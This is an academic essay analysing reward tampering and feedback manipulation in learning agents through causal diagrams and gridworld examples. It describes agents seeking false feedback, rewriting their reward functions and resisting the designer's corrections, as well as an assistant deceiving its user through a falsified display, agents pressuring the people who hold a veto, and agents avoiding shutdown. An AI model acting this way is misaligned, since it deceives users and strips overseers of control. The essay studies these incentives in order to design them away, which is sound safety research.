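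The chess case fits this pattern if we treat the swap as the treatment and each result of the coin toss as a patient:

| Coin | Probability that the agent's goal is a White win, without the swap | With the swap | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

This table assumes that the swap doesn't change how the coin lands. If the swap also reversed the coin, as in the pair of worlds that makes this process uninfluenceable, both individual effects would be zero, and the agent couldn't tell which case it was in. Experiments have the same limit, because nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug.

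Carey's version needs a different cause, however. Suppose the two parents answer independently, which makes the child's learning process unriggable. Changing an answer from "doctor" to "banker" always changes the reward function the child adopts, so the data have an average effect of 1 on the probability of R_B. Any process that learns from answers will show some such effect. If the cause is instead the child's choice of parent, asking the mother rather than the father makes no difference when the parents agree, raises the probability of R_B by 1 when only the mother would say "banker", and lowers it by 1 when only the father would. The last two cases are equally likely, so the average effect is zero, as Carey's reading requires.

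The cause should therefore be the agent's policy. A reply in the discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* supports this choice: the AI's actions can influence what a person says, so what the person says is not a fixed fact for the AI to discover.

It also matters which effect we measure. An agent that looks at a coin to learn which reward function is right changes its estimate whichever way the coin has landed. The average effect is zero, as it is for swapping the goals in chess. A rule against individual effects on the estimate would forbid honest learning. Looking does not change the right reward function, which is the one that η assigns to the environment.

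Unriggability applies to every partial history, so the average effect must be zero in every group of environments that the agent could identify before it acts. A drug with no average effect is still useful to a doctor who can tell which patients it will help, and an agent could similarly exploit knowledge of its environment. If the agent could identify its exact environment before acting, each group would contain only one environment, so the average effect would be the individual effect.

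With these changes, Carey's comparison holds up well. Under an uninfluenceable process, the agent's policy has no effect on the right reward function in any environment. Under an unriggable process, the policy has no average effect on the learned reward function, given anything the agent may have observed. But testing the two conditions on a sample of runs could give confusing results. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* shows that in many realistic experiments, a test can reject Neyman's hypothesis while a test of Fisher's stronger hypothesis fails to reject it.

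### Design choices inside the estimate

Armstrong describes most of the probabilities in the divided graph as natural. The reward, for example, comes from applying the reward function to the states. The exceptions are how the data depend on Θ* and how the reward function depends on the data. Armstrong calls the estimate P_rt(R | D) complex, and another reader asked whether this referred to Everitt and Hutter's use of the expected value of Θ*, given the data, as the parameter of the reward function. Armstrong replied that the estimate can be defined in many ways, so it contains a lot of "contingent structure". In the undivided model, that structure belongs to ρ, and P_lp is only the instruction to apply ρ.

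Suppose the agent has heard "diamond" from the expert and then "rock" from the fool. It should collect rocks if only the latest answer counts, and diamonds if only the first does. If both answers count equally, it is evenly split between the two, and if it knows who the fool is, it is certain that it should collect diamonds. All of these rules can have the same arrow from the data to the reward function, provided the data include the speaker's name, but only some of them give the agent a reason to visit the fool.

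Averaging the parameter, the method in the reader's question, is another such choice. It is harmless in the rocks-and-diamonds world because the reward there is a weighted count. If the weight on rocks is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average weight is 0, and a rock is also worth 0 on average. But suppose a heating system's user is equally likely to want the room at 18 or 24 degrees, and the system earns 1 for coming within a degree of the right temperature. The average parameter is 21, so using it would give a room at 21 degrees the full reward, although that room would earn nothing under either real possibility. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that they often write as if Bayes' rule gave a single estimate, when it gives a probability for each possible reward function.

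The same reader asked whether it would be enough for an agent to judge possible futures by its current beliefs about how likely they are. Armstrong's reply doesn't address this, but the example of the expert and the fool suggests that it would not. The agent in that example gains from visiting the fool, even though it predicts his answer perfectly, because the reward model treats the answer as reliable. Current beliefs prevent this kind of manipulation only if the agent also uses them to interpret the answer through Bayes' rule.

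Bayes' rule in turn needs assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that preferences are not simply facts about the universe, so an AI needs "bridging assumptions" to learn them, such as what to conclude when someone orders Sichuan hot pot in a restaurant. In Everitt and Hutter's model, such an assumption belongs in the probability of the data given Θ*. In the undivided model, it belongs in ρ, or in η if the process is uninfluenceable. Translating between the models doesn't test the assumption. If it is wrong, an uninfluenceable process can learn the wrong preferences in either model.

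## What the agent is assumed to know, query and change

Translating between the two models does not change their assumptions, many of which concern the agent's access to different parts of the causal graph. The agent may know a part, may be able to query it for the score it would give an imagined state, and may be able to change it by acting.

| Part of the model | Does the agent know it? | Can the agent query it? | Can the agent change it? |
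|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward function, Θ* | No | No | No |
| Laws of the environment | Not at first, but it can learn them by watching what happens | No | No |
| State, S_t | Yes, if it sees the whole world | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| Data, D_t | Yes, once they arrive | Doesn't apply | Yes, through the state |
| Implemented reward function, Θ_t | Only if the designer reveals it or the agent can work it out | Only if the designer allows it | Yes, through the data or by rewriting the program |

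### Knowing the reward

A standard reinforcement learner receives its reward as a number at every step, so it can see how well it is doing without knowing the reward function. An agent that tries to maximise the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ*), receives no such number and can't compute it without knowing Θ*. Everitt and Hutter point out that this agent never knows exactly how much reward it is accumulating, and often doesn't find out even at the end of the episode.

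Suppose the agent in the example of the expert and the fool starts with the fool and has two actions left. It knows that the fool says "rock" to everyone, so it still thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it collects two rocks, it earns either 2 or 0, for an average of 1. If it visits the expert first, it learns what the user wants but has only one action left, and it earns 0.625 on average. So the agent does best to collect the rocks, and the episode ends before it learns whether it earned 2 or 0.

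Such an agent never sees the intended reward, so it can't learn from it by trial and error. In Everitt and Hutter's algorithm, the agent plans instead. For each policy it might follow, it simulates the states and data that could result, uses Bayes' rule to work out what those data would imply about Θ*, and scores the states accordingly.

Planning also requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. Everitt and Hutter usually assume for simplicity that the agent already has a perfect one. To drop this assumption, they add a hidden node for the environment's laws, with an arrow to each state. The agent has no direct evidence of the user's wishes, but it does have direct evidence of these laws, because at every step it observes a state, an action and the state that followed.

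### Asking the current reward function

Everitt and Hutter give some of their agents query access to the reward function, so the agent can find out a state's reward without visiting it. An agent that knows a fixed reward function has query access automatically. If the function is fixed but unknown, the designer must reveal its parameter, which adds an information link from that parameter to each action. If the function can change, the designer must tell the agent which part of the world is the reward parameter and which part is the state being scored. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, that means giving the agent the reward formula and pointing out the two parameter tiles.

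Querying the reward function is often practical because it is usually a program on a nearby computer. The program must also be able to read the agent's description of an imagined state. A function that takes board positions as input can't score a plan that the agent represents as a sequence of camera images. The designer can avoid this mismatch by training the reward function on the agent's own representation or defining it in terms of the agent's observations. If the reward function is a person's judgement, a query means asking that person, which is an action that affects the world.

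Query access gives the agent the implemented reward function, including its mistakes, but doesn't reveal Θ*. If the agent learns its reward function from data, a query returns the reward function implied by the data so far. For example, if the agent has just received data from the fool, the query will show a high reward for rocks.

A model trained on past rewards does not do the same job, because it learns to predict the reward the agent will receive, and tampering can raise that reward. Many reinforcement learners that plan ahead learn such a model alongside a model of how states change.

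Take the board with one diamond and two rocks, and suppose both parameters have their intended values. The agent considers a plan to step on the rock tile, which flips that parameter to +1, and then push all three objects into the goal area. The current reward function scores the final board at

1 − 2 = −1.

Now suppose the agent has stepped on the tile by accident a few times and seen that rocks then earn reward. A good model of its past rewards predicts

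1 + 2 = 3

for the same plan. An agent that plans with the learned model will therefore tamper, while one that scores the final board with the current function will deliver only the diamond, for a reward of 1.

The learned model is right about the reward the agent would receive, so making it more accurate doesn't help. The problem may also take time to appear, because the model may not predict that tampering increases reward until the agent has received some reward that way. Until then, the agent may look as well behaved as one with query access.

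### What actions reach

The agent's actions affect later states, and through them the data, the implemented reward function and the observed reward. If the agent can change the reward program, its actions also affect Θ_t directly. The graph has no path from an action to Θ*, to the laws of the environment or to anything that has already happened.

Designers usually want to know what incentives the agent has to influence the data, as well as whether it can reach them. A suitably designed agent would influence the data only to get better information about the user's wishes, provided that several other arrows are absent from the causal diagram.

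Everitt and Hutter assume that the implemented reward function (Θ_t) affects the rest of the world (S_{t+1}) only through the agent's choices. This holds exactly in their gridworld, where only the agent reacts to the parameter tiles. They mention that it fails in open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code.

Suppose the agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The agent's reward function counts only its own earnings, so the agent defects. Its opponent is FairBot, which Levine describes as a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. FairBot reads the agent's code, finds no such proof and defects, so the agent earns 1.

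Before the game, however, the agent can rewrite its reward function to value cooperation above any gain from defecting. If FairBot can then prove from the new code that the agent will cooperate, both players cooperate and the agent earns 3. The *old* reward function also prefers 3 to 1. So even an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function has a reason to change that function, along the path

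A_1 → Θ_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The user may welcome the deal. Everitt and Hutter say that an agent may need to change its reward function to make good contracts. But Levine warns that programs that can read each other could also collude against the people they work for.

A related arrow runs from the future reward function to the current function's score. It would exist if, for example, the current function gave a bonus for still being in force next week. The agent would then have a reason to protect that function from the user, even if nobody else could read it.

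**D_t → S_{t+1}.** The data must not affect later states except through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail because giving feedback takes time and effort. Suppose a user can say "yes" in a second but needs ten minutes to explain a "no". The longer answer leaves her less time for other things, which changes the state. An agent that values her time then has a reason to ask questions she'll answer with "yes", regardless of what it learns from the answers.

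If every answer took the same time, the designer could treat that time as an effect of asking the question. The arrow would then run from the agent's action to the state, and the data would still have no separate effect on the state. The assumption that the data have no such effect fails only when the time depends on what the user says. The agent may still be acting out of consideration for her in that case, but we can no longer conclude from the graph that it wants her answers only for information.

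**Laws of the environment → D_t.** If the agent has a perfect model of the environment, the data can teach it nothing more about how the world works. Otherwise, the graph must also assume that the data depend on the user's wishes and the current state but not on the unknown laws. People's reactions often violate this assumption. A robot that doesn't know whether a cup is hot could find out by handing it to its user and watching her face. It would still be seeking information, but about the cup rather than her wishes, and it might burn her.

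Such reactions are also easy to misread. Suppose the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and there is an even chance that a pit lies between the agent and the diamond. The user can see the pit, but the agent can't. She shouts "stop" if the agent heads for a diamond she doesn't want or for a pit. An agent that treats her shout purely as evidence about her wishes becomes certain that she wants rocks. The correct calculation is

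P(rocks | "stop") = 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3,

because a user who wants diamonds would also shout half the time. The chance that there is a pit also rises to 2/3.

**D_t → R_t.** Once we fix the intended reward function, the reward must depend on the state and not on the data. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that runs a city's water, electricity and traffic and learns the residents' preferences from a website. Residents might value having a say, whatever the program then decides. If the reward function counts the preferences they submit, the program earns reward for every submission, even one that contains no new information. In their story, the program discovers that it can submit preferences to itself, and these submissions would earn reward too. The designer could instead record in the state which residents took part, and use the content of their submissions only as data.

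### Why the designer has to supply the likelihood

An agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn Θ* needs the likelihood, P(D_t | S_t, Θ*), which gives the probability of each answer for each thing the user might want. Everitt and Hutter argue that the agent can't learn the likelihood from its data, because it never observes Θ*. The agent can estimate its chance of getting a diamond by trying a hundred times and counting the successes. To estimate the expert's reliability the same way, it would have to count how often the expert says "diamond" when the user wants diamonds, which it can't do without observing what the user wants.

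The agent can't learn from more experience whether the expert tells the truth. Suppose it serves many users in turn, each equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the expert names each object about half the time. Any sequence of answers is equally probable whether the expert always tells the truth or always names the wrong object, so the answers can't change the agent's belief about which kind of expert it has. If the expert is truthful but the designer has told the agent that the expert always lies, the agent will pursue the wrong object for every user. It never sees the intended reward, so it gets no sign that anything is wrong.

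The designer therefore has to specify the likelihood. Part of this is usually straightforward, since someone who prefers diamonds will tend to pick them up. It is harder to specify how the data depend on the state, because the state includes anything the agent has done to the person giving the feedback. Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases include a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and false memories of the agent's good deeds. To get the likelihood right, the designer would have to specify the probability that a drugged user approves, for each thing the user might really want, before anyone has thought of the drug.

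Errors in these assumptions lead directly to bad behaviour. Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that the expert and the fool are equally reliable, each naming the right object 80 per cent of the time. The user wants diamonds, and the agent hears "diamond" from the expert and "rock" from the fool. The two answers cancel out, so the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want either. It values a rock at 0.5 and an attempt at a diamond at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so it collects rocks that the user doesn't want. This happens even though the agent reasons correctly from the assumption and its learning process is uninfluenceable in the formal sense.

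A designer can look for evidence outside the model, for example by giving volunteers known goals and recording how they answer an agent's questions. Θ* is known in that experiment, so the designer can estimate the likelihood by counting. But using the estimate for a real user requires assuming that the user behaves as the volunteers did, including in situations the experiment didn't cover.

### Channels and time steps

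All these graphs also assume that the agent has a definite channel for its actions, another for its inputs, and a fixed sequence of time steps. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold for agents that improve themselves or copy themselves onto other machines. If an agent runs on two computers, it is unclear which copy's choice is A_t. If one copy sends the other a message about what the user wants, it is unclear whether the message is data or part of the agent's own memory.

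The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time steps, so its total depends on how long each step lasts. Suppose it earns 1 at every step while a diamond is in the goal area. Over ten minutes, it earns 10 if a step lasts a minute and 600 if a step lasts a second. An agent that could change the clock could raise its reward without moving another diamond or changing the reward function. Everitt and Hutter suggest that it might speed up the steps when reward is high and slow them down when reward is low. It might also improve its hardware to do more thinking in each step.

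A causal influence diagram has a fixed set of nodes, with one decision and one reward for each step, so it can't directly represent an action that creates more steps, even with an added arrow. The designer would have to redraw the diagram with the clock as part of the state and with rewards attached to a measure of time that the agent can't alter.

### What capable agents must have learned

The agent also has to know the causal graph, or at least act as if it does. Everitt and Hutter expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to learn the graph, but they didn't formalize this. Several later theorems make part of it precise by showing that an agent must have learned how its environment works to perform well under enough different conditions.

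*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision in an environment that researchers can alter. An alteration might set a variable to a fixed value, shift it, or hide something that the agent normally sees. The agent knows which alteration is in force. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the highest expected utility possible. If its regret is zero under every such alteration and every random mixture of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to the regret.

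The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. In a small example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an agent guesses whether a hidden variable A is 0 or 1 and earns 1 if it is right. A depends on another variable, B. When B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7. The researcher sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise forces A to be 1. The two guesses are then worth

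- 0.7q for guessing 0;
- 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q for guessing 1.

The two guesses are equally good when q is 5/7, so the best guess changes there. A researcher who sees only where the agent switches can calculate the 0.7 from that point. The researcher then sets B to 1 with probability q and otherwise forces A to be 0. The best guess now changes at q = 5/9, which shows that A is 0 with probability 0.1 when B is 1, so B must affect A. The agent couldn't have switched at the right points unless its policy contained this information in some form.

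Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: a causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function that depends on the same variables. An agent that learned its model while collecting diamonds could use it to collect rocks as soon as its reward function changed. If the model covered the feedback channel, the agent could also use it to plan a visit to the fool. Designers therefore can't count on a capable agent staying ignorant of ways to tamper.

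However, the 2024 theorem doesn't cover tampering. It applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment on which the utility depends, such as a diagnosis or a prediction, whereas an agent that tampers gets its reward by changing that environment. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in a workshop paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. In their example, a program controls a sprinkler and earns reward when the grass is wet, so its decisions change the state that determines its reward.

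The workshop version of the proof assumes that the researcher already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, this includes the arrow from the agent's action to the reward parameters, which makes direct tampering possible. The method can recover more distant parts of the graph, but it doesn't test whether the agent has learned this arrow.

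These theorems also assume that the researcher knows the agent's utility function. Levine notes that without this knowledge, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know how its user's behaviour depends on her wishes can't infer those wishes from her behaviour alone. So the theorems support the assumption that a capable agent learns how the world works, but they give no reason to expect it to learn Θ* or the likelihood.

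Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps in a world they can see completely. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Its success rate on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. Its policy then determines the probability P of each change of state to within

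√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an attempt at a diamond, P is 0.25. If the agent can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals at half the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.09. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet these conditions without learning about a rare accident that opens a way to tamper. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from even perfect performance on goals that concern only the next step. An agent that considers only immediate results may therefore lack both the knowledge and the motive for long-term tampering.

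*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakens the conditions further. The agent needs only low average regret over a suitable set of goals, whereas the earlier result required it to do well on every one. It may also randomize its choice of actions. Its behaviour still reveals how each action changes the probabilities of the next state, but in general it doesn't reveal what would have happened in the same situation if the agent had acted differently. One of Everitt and Hutter's designs needs this knowledge because it scores the agent by the feedback it would have received under another policy.

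The result also doesn't generally identify causal relations between parts of the state at the same moment, and separating data from states depends on those relations. For example, an agent may predict perfectly that if it visits the fool, it will be beside him and will then hear "rock". Those predictions alone don't show whether the agent's position affects the answer or the answer affects its position.

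## Agent designs that remove the motive to manipulate data

A standard agent has a reason to visit the fool because it scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force by then. Everitt and Hutter describe four agents that score future states differently. Each replaces the parameter in R(S_k; Θ_k), the reward at a future step k, with one that is harder to manipulate or less tempting:

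| Agent | Parameter it uses at time t to score a future state S_k |
|---|---|
| Standard | Θ_k, which depends on all the data up to step k |
| TI-aware and TI-unaware | Θ_t, which depends only on the data so far |
| Bayesian | Θ*, the intended one, which the agent has to infer |
| Counterfactual | Θ̃, which the reward model would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy |

"TI" stands for time-inconsistency, a mismatch between what the agent pursues now and what it will pursue later. The TI-aware agent takes this mismatch into account when it plans, and the TI-unaware agent doesn't.

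### Planning for a change of goal

Judging plans by the current reward function is an idea that Everitt and Hutter trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its reward function. If the machine evaluates simulated futures with the function it has now, it gains nothing by installing an easier one. In an agent that learns from data, the same change removes the path

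A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2,

because Θ_2 no longer scores the plans the agent makes at step 1.

But the agent will choose again at step 2, and by then it will be serving Θ_2. The TI-aware agent takes this into account by planning backwards. It starts with its last decision and works out, for every state and reward function it might have by then, which action that function would favour. It then moves back one step and repeats the calculation, taking the later choices as given, until it reaches the present. It therefore knows that hearing "rock" would send it after rocks. If it currently values diamonds, that is a loss, so it has a reason to avoid the answer. The remaining path is

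A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

This path runs through one of the agent's own actions, so the agent would normally care about the data only as information. That doesn't hold here because A_2 may serve a different reward function from A_1. Everitt and Hutter model the agent at each step as a separate player, and the current player has an incentive to control what the next one does.

An example on a board illustrates the result. An expert and a fool both chase the TI-aware agent to give it feedback, and the agent runs from both. It adopts the reward function of whoever catches it first, and from then on flees only from the other. This behaviour is useful when the threat to the reward function is an accident or a hacker. It is a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to learn from its user, because the agent resists correct feedback as much as false feedback.

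### A learner that screens its experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements this principle in a learning agent. Many reinforcement learners store their experiences, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and train on them repeatedly. When a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, this method tests the experience before storing it. It trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the agent's existing estimates of reward and long-term value to score how each copy would behave, and stores the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

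One test used a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock to +10, although the true reward stays at −1. The agent first trained on a board without the switch. On the full board, an ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the screening agent rejected experiences that would have led it to favour rocks. In this task and six others, the screening agent did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

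The method is TI-aware in the sense that it predicts how an experience would change the agent's later behaviour and judges that change by the agent's present values. However, it resists feedback by discarding it and doesn't teach the agent to run away from anyone. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that relying on present values can entrench bad preferences if the starting point is badly calibrated. In one of the gridworlds, an agent that skipped the initial training on safe experiences did no better than the ordinary learner.

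If the agent's score for a policy is always within ε of the policy's true expected reward, the method provably rejects any experience that would lower the true reward by more than 2ε. This guarantee weakens as the agent's estimates become less accurate, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

The researchers also removed the screening and froze the reward model after the initial training. The agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, which makes it harder to say how much the screening itself achieves. Screening mattered where the initial reward model contained errors. It also made training between 1.8 and 4.2 times slower on the continuous-control tasks, in which the agent moves simulated robot bodies. In most of the tests, the method scored the two copies in the true environment, but an agent in the real world would have to use its own model of the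 environment instead.

### Ignoring the change of goal

The TI-unaware agent also judges its plans by the current reward function, but it plans as if that function will never change. At each step it does the following:

1. It runs the reward model on the data so far to get Θ_t.
2. For each policy it might follow, it simulates the future states.
3. It adds up R(S_k; Θ_t) over those states.
4. It takes the first action of the best policy, then starts again from step 1 with any new data.

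New data change what the agent pursues, but the agent never expects this. In its planning model, all its later actions serve Θ_t, so future data affect neither its choices nor its rewards. Because the model has no causal path from the data to the rewards, the agent has no goal concerning the data.

In the expert-and-fool example, the agent has just heard "diamond" from the expert and applies that answer to the whole episode. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock is worth 0, while trying for a diamond twice is worth 0.5, so the agent looks for diamonds.

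The design depends on the agent holding a false belief, which a capable agent might correct. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the training algorithm affects whether this happens. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will next take the action that looks best, so it may be TI-unaware by nature. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next. If a change of goal regularly alters that action, an agent trained with SARSA can detect the effect and learn to avoid the change.

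Because the agent has no goal concerning the data, it also won't look for them. If it had started with the fool, it would collect rocks and never seek out the expert. If it starts with no feedback, it may wander until it happens to meet one of the two. On Everitt and Hutter's board it is much more likely to meet the expert, and they warn that designers of real systems must likewise make correct feedback much more common than false feedback. The agent also doesn't protect its reward function. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses the tile that makes diamonds worth −1, the agent will take that route and then start avoiding diamonds.

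A more dangerous case is an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The user wants only a million diamonds, and the agent may understand people well enough to predict that she will withdraw the reward for diamonds after the first million. But its current reward function rewards every diamond, so it starts the process anyway. When the user corrects the reward function, the agent accepts the correction at once, but the process continues to make diamonds.

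Everitt and Hutter propose training the reward model to penalise such plans before the agent can carry them out. This requires the reward model to stay ahead of the agent's abilities. One way they mention to achieve this is recursive reward modelling, in which previously trained assistants help the user evaluate what the agent is doing.

An agent that is indifferent to getting a new reward function may also still avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off delivers no diamonds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent will not switch itself off if it expects more reward from continuing. In the paper's model, an agent gets no reward after it switches off. The result follows almost directly from the definition of "optimal", but it applies to the TI-unaware agent, because that agent ignores changes to its goal but not to its ability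 to act. Everitt and Hutter set this problem aside and consider only corrections to the agent's objective.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a related approach, the training method that Lindner described on AXRP. The agent optimises only for the near term. To make up for this, its reward includes an overseer's approval of steps that look promising for the future. A visit to the fool then has to earn approval in its own right. The drawback is that the agent can pursue only those long-term plans whose early steps the overseer recognises as good.

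### Inferring the intended reward function

The Bayesian agent tries to maximise the sum of R(S_k; Θ*). It plans by scoring simulated states according to what the simulated data would imply about Θ*. Scoring by Θ* removes the path D_t → Θ_t → R_t. The data still change the agent's estimate of Θ*, but not its objective.

By conservation of expected evidence, the agent can't expect any policy to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If it knows that the fool says "rock" to everyone, the fool's answer doesn't change the agent's belief. After hearing "diamond" from the expert, the agent assigns a value of 0 to asking the fool and collecting a rock, and 0.5 to making two attempts at a diamond. The TI-unaware agent assigns the same values.

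In 2019 Everitt and Hutter claimed that this agent has no incentive to tamper with feedback. By 2021 the claim was that the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. The mathematics hardly changed, because the 2019 definition of tampering already excluded influence that serves only to gain information. But the later wording is more useful to a designer because it identifies the agent's remaining incentive to influence the data.

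That remaining goal has advantages. It gives the Bayesian agent a reason to repair a broken feedback channel, which the TI-unaware agent would leave broken. The Bayesian agent also expects to learn more about Θ*, so it may avoid starting the unstoppable diamond process. If there is a fair chance that the user will later say "enough", it would prefer a process it can stop.

However, an agent that wants information may get it in ways its user would hate. It might wake her at night with questions, read her diary or interrogate her by force. All of these could make the data more informative, so the graph does not rule them out. The agent will refrain only if it already believes that she minds, which is part of what it is trying to learn.

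An assistant may even deceive its user to learn what she wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has the same reward function as its user but doesn't know all of her preferences. The user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a great deal about whether a machine is built around GPUs or CPUs, but only slightly about which company made the CPUs. Later the assistant will have to choose a machine for her.

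If both machines on offer have ordinary processors, her choice will reveal only her minor preference, which is about the manufacturer. To learn which type of machine she prefers, the assistant can alter her screen so that one of them appears to have graphics processors, and watch which she picks. Suppose the right type is worth 10 to her and the right manufacturer 1. The false display lowers her expected value by 0.5, because she no longer chooses by manufacturer. But it raises her expected value by 5, because the assistant can later choose the right type every time instead of half the time. The assistant therefore does better by misleading her, and its only reason for doing so is to make its data informative.

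Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer needs to do this if the two can communicate freely, so that she can say which type she prefers. The need also disappears if she considers what her choice will teach the assistant when she makes it. They doubt that either remedy is always realistic. Answering questions takes time, and few people would pick the machine they like less just to inform the assistant.

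### When the likelihood is wrong

The Bayesian agent's good behaviour depends on the likelihood that the designer supplies. Everitt and Hutter mention a designer who gives the expert and the fool equal credibility, but they don't calculate the effect. To add some figures, suppose the agent takes each of them to name the right object 90 per cent of the time, and initially considers rocks and diamonds equally likely. After the expert says "diamond", its belief that the user wants diamonds is 0.9. If the fool then says "rock", it becomes

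(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The two answers cancel out, as they did when the agent assumed both sources were 80 per cent reliable, and the agent again collects rocks.

The same mistake can also send the agent to the fool in the first place. Suppose it has heard the expert and has five actions left. If it tries for a diamond every time, it expects

5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.125.

If it first asks someone else, it expects to hear "diamond" with probability 0.82, which would raise its belief to about 0.99, and "rock" with probability 0.18, which would lower it to 0.5. It would then look for diamonds in the first case and collect rocks in the second, for an expected total of

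4 × (0.82 × 0.25 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5) ≈ 1.17.

Asking is therefore worthwhile, and the agent rates the fool as good a source as the expert. If it asks the fool, he says "rock", and the agent spends the other four actions collecting rocks that the user doesn't want.

The agent was not trying to obtain an easier goal. Before asking, it expected its belief in diamonds to average 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, its starting value, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Under its own assumptions, its learning process is uninfluenceable. In reality the fool always says "rock", so anyone who knew this could have predicted that the agent's belief in diamonds would fall.

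A wrong likelihood can also make the agent ignore a genuine correction. Suppose earlier evidence has made it 99 per cent sure that the user wants diamonds. The user, who always tells the truth, says "rock", but the agent assumes she is right only 90 per cent of the time. Its confidence in diamonds falls only to about 92 per cent, so it concludes that she probably made a mistake and keeps looking for diamonds.

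Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with this kind of confidence, which regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being overruled, benefits from making people less likely to overrule it. On Clark's account, this holds even if the goal is human welfare, because the agent can influence the few people who hold the veto without harming everyone else. Clark exempts agents that are uncertain of their objectives, which prefer to defer to people if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the people respond rationally. The Bayesian agent is exempt at first because it is uncertain, but each answer it trusts too much brings it closer to treating its goal as settled. Clark concedes that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size.

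The designer might notice the error and try to correct the likelihood, but the agent may resist. The agent whose belief in diamonds has fallen to 0.5 expects a reward of 0.5 from each rock. If the designer tells it to disregard the fool, it will go back to looking for diamonds, from which it currently expects only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 per attempt. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction. The Bayesian agent protects the rule by which it learns a reward function in the same way that the TI-aware agent protected its reward function.

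Everitt and Hutter propose making the agent TI-unaware of only the likelihood. The agent would still plan for new data and prefer informative data, but it would plan as if its way of interpreting data will never change, so it would have no reason to stop the designer from changing it. Without some such provision, they say, the agent may not tolerate even the corrections that the TI-unaware agent accepts.

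### Learning from what would have happened

The counterfactual agent learns from data that its own behaviour didn't produce. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that contains a reward function. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put there an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function. They could instead tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write whatever it likes, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been inside.

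The same construction can make any learning process ρ uninfluenceable. The designer picks a fixed default policy π and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ),

where the sum runs over complete histories. For each environment μ, the formula considers what would have happened under the default policy and what the original process would have learned from it. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent really does.

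In the career example, if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career originally depended on whom it chose to ask. The formula settles this case by using a default policy. If the default is to ask the mother, the banker function gets a probability of 1, whatever the child does. If the default is to ask the father, the doctor function gets a probability of 1, and if the default is to toss a coin between them, each function gets one half. The agent no longer makes the choice, but someone still has to choose the default policy.

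Everitt and Hutter's version adds a step for inferring the user's wishes. To evaluate a policy, the agent does the following:

1. It simulates the states and data that the policy would lead to.
2. It infers Θ* from them by Bayes' rule.
3. It predicts the data that a user with those wishes would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start.
4. It runs an ordinary reward model on the predicted data to get Θ̃.
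5. It adds up R(S_k; Θ̃) over the states from step 1.

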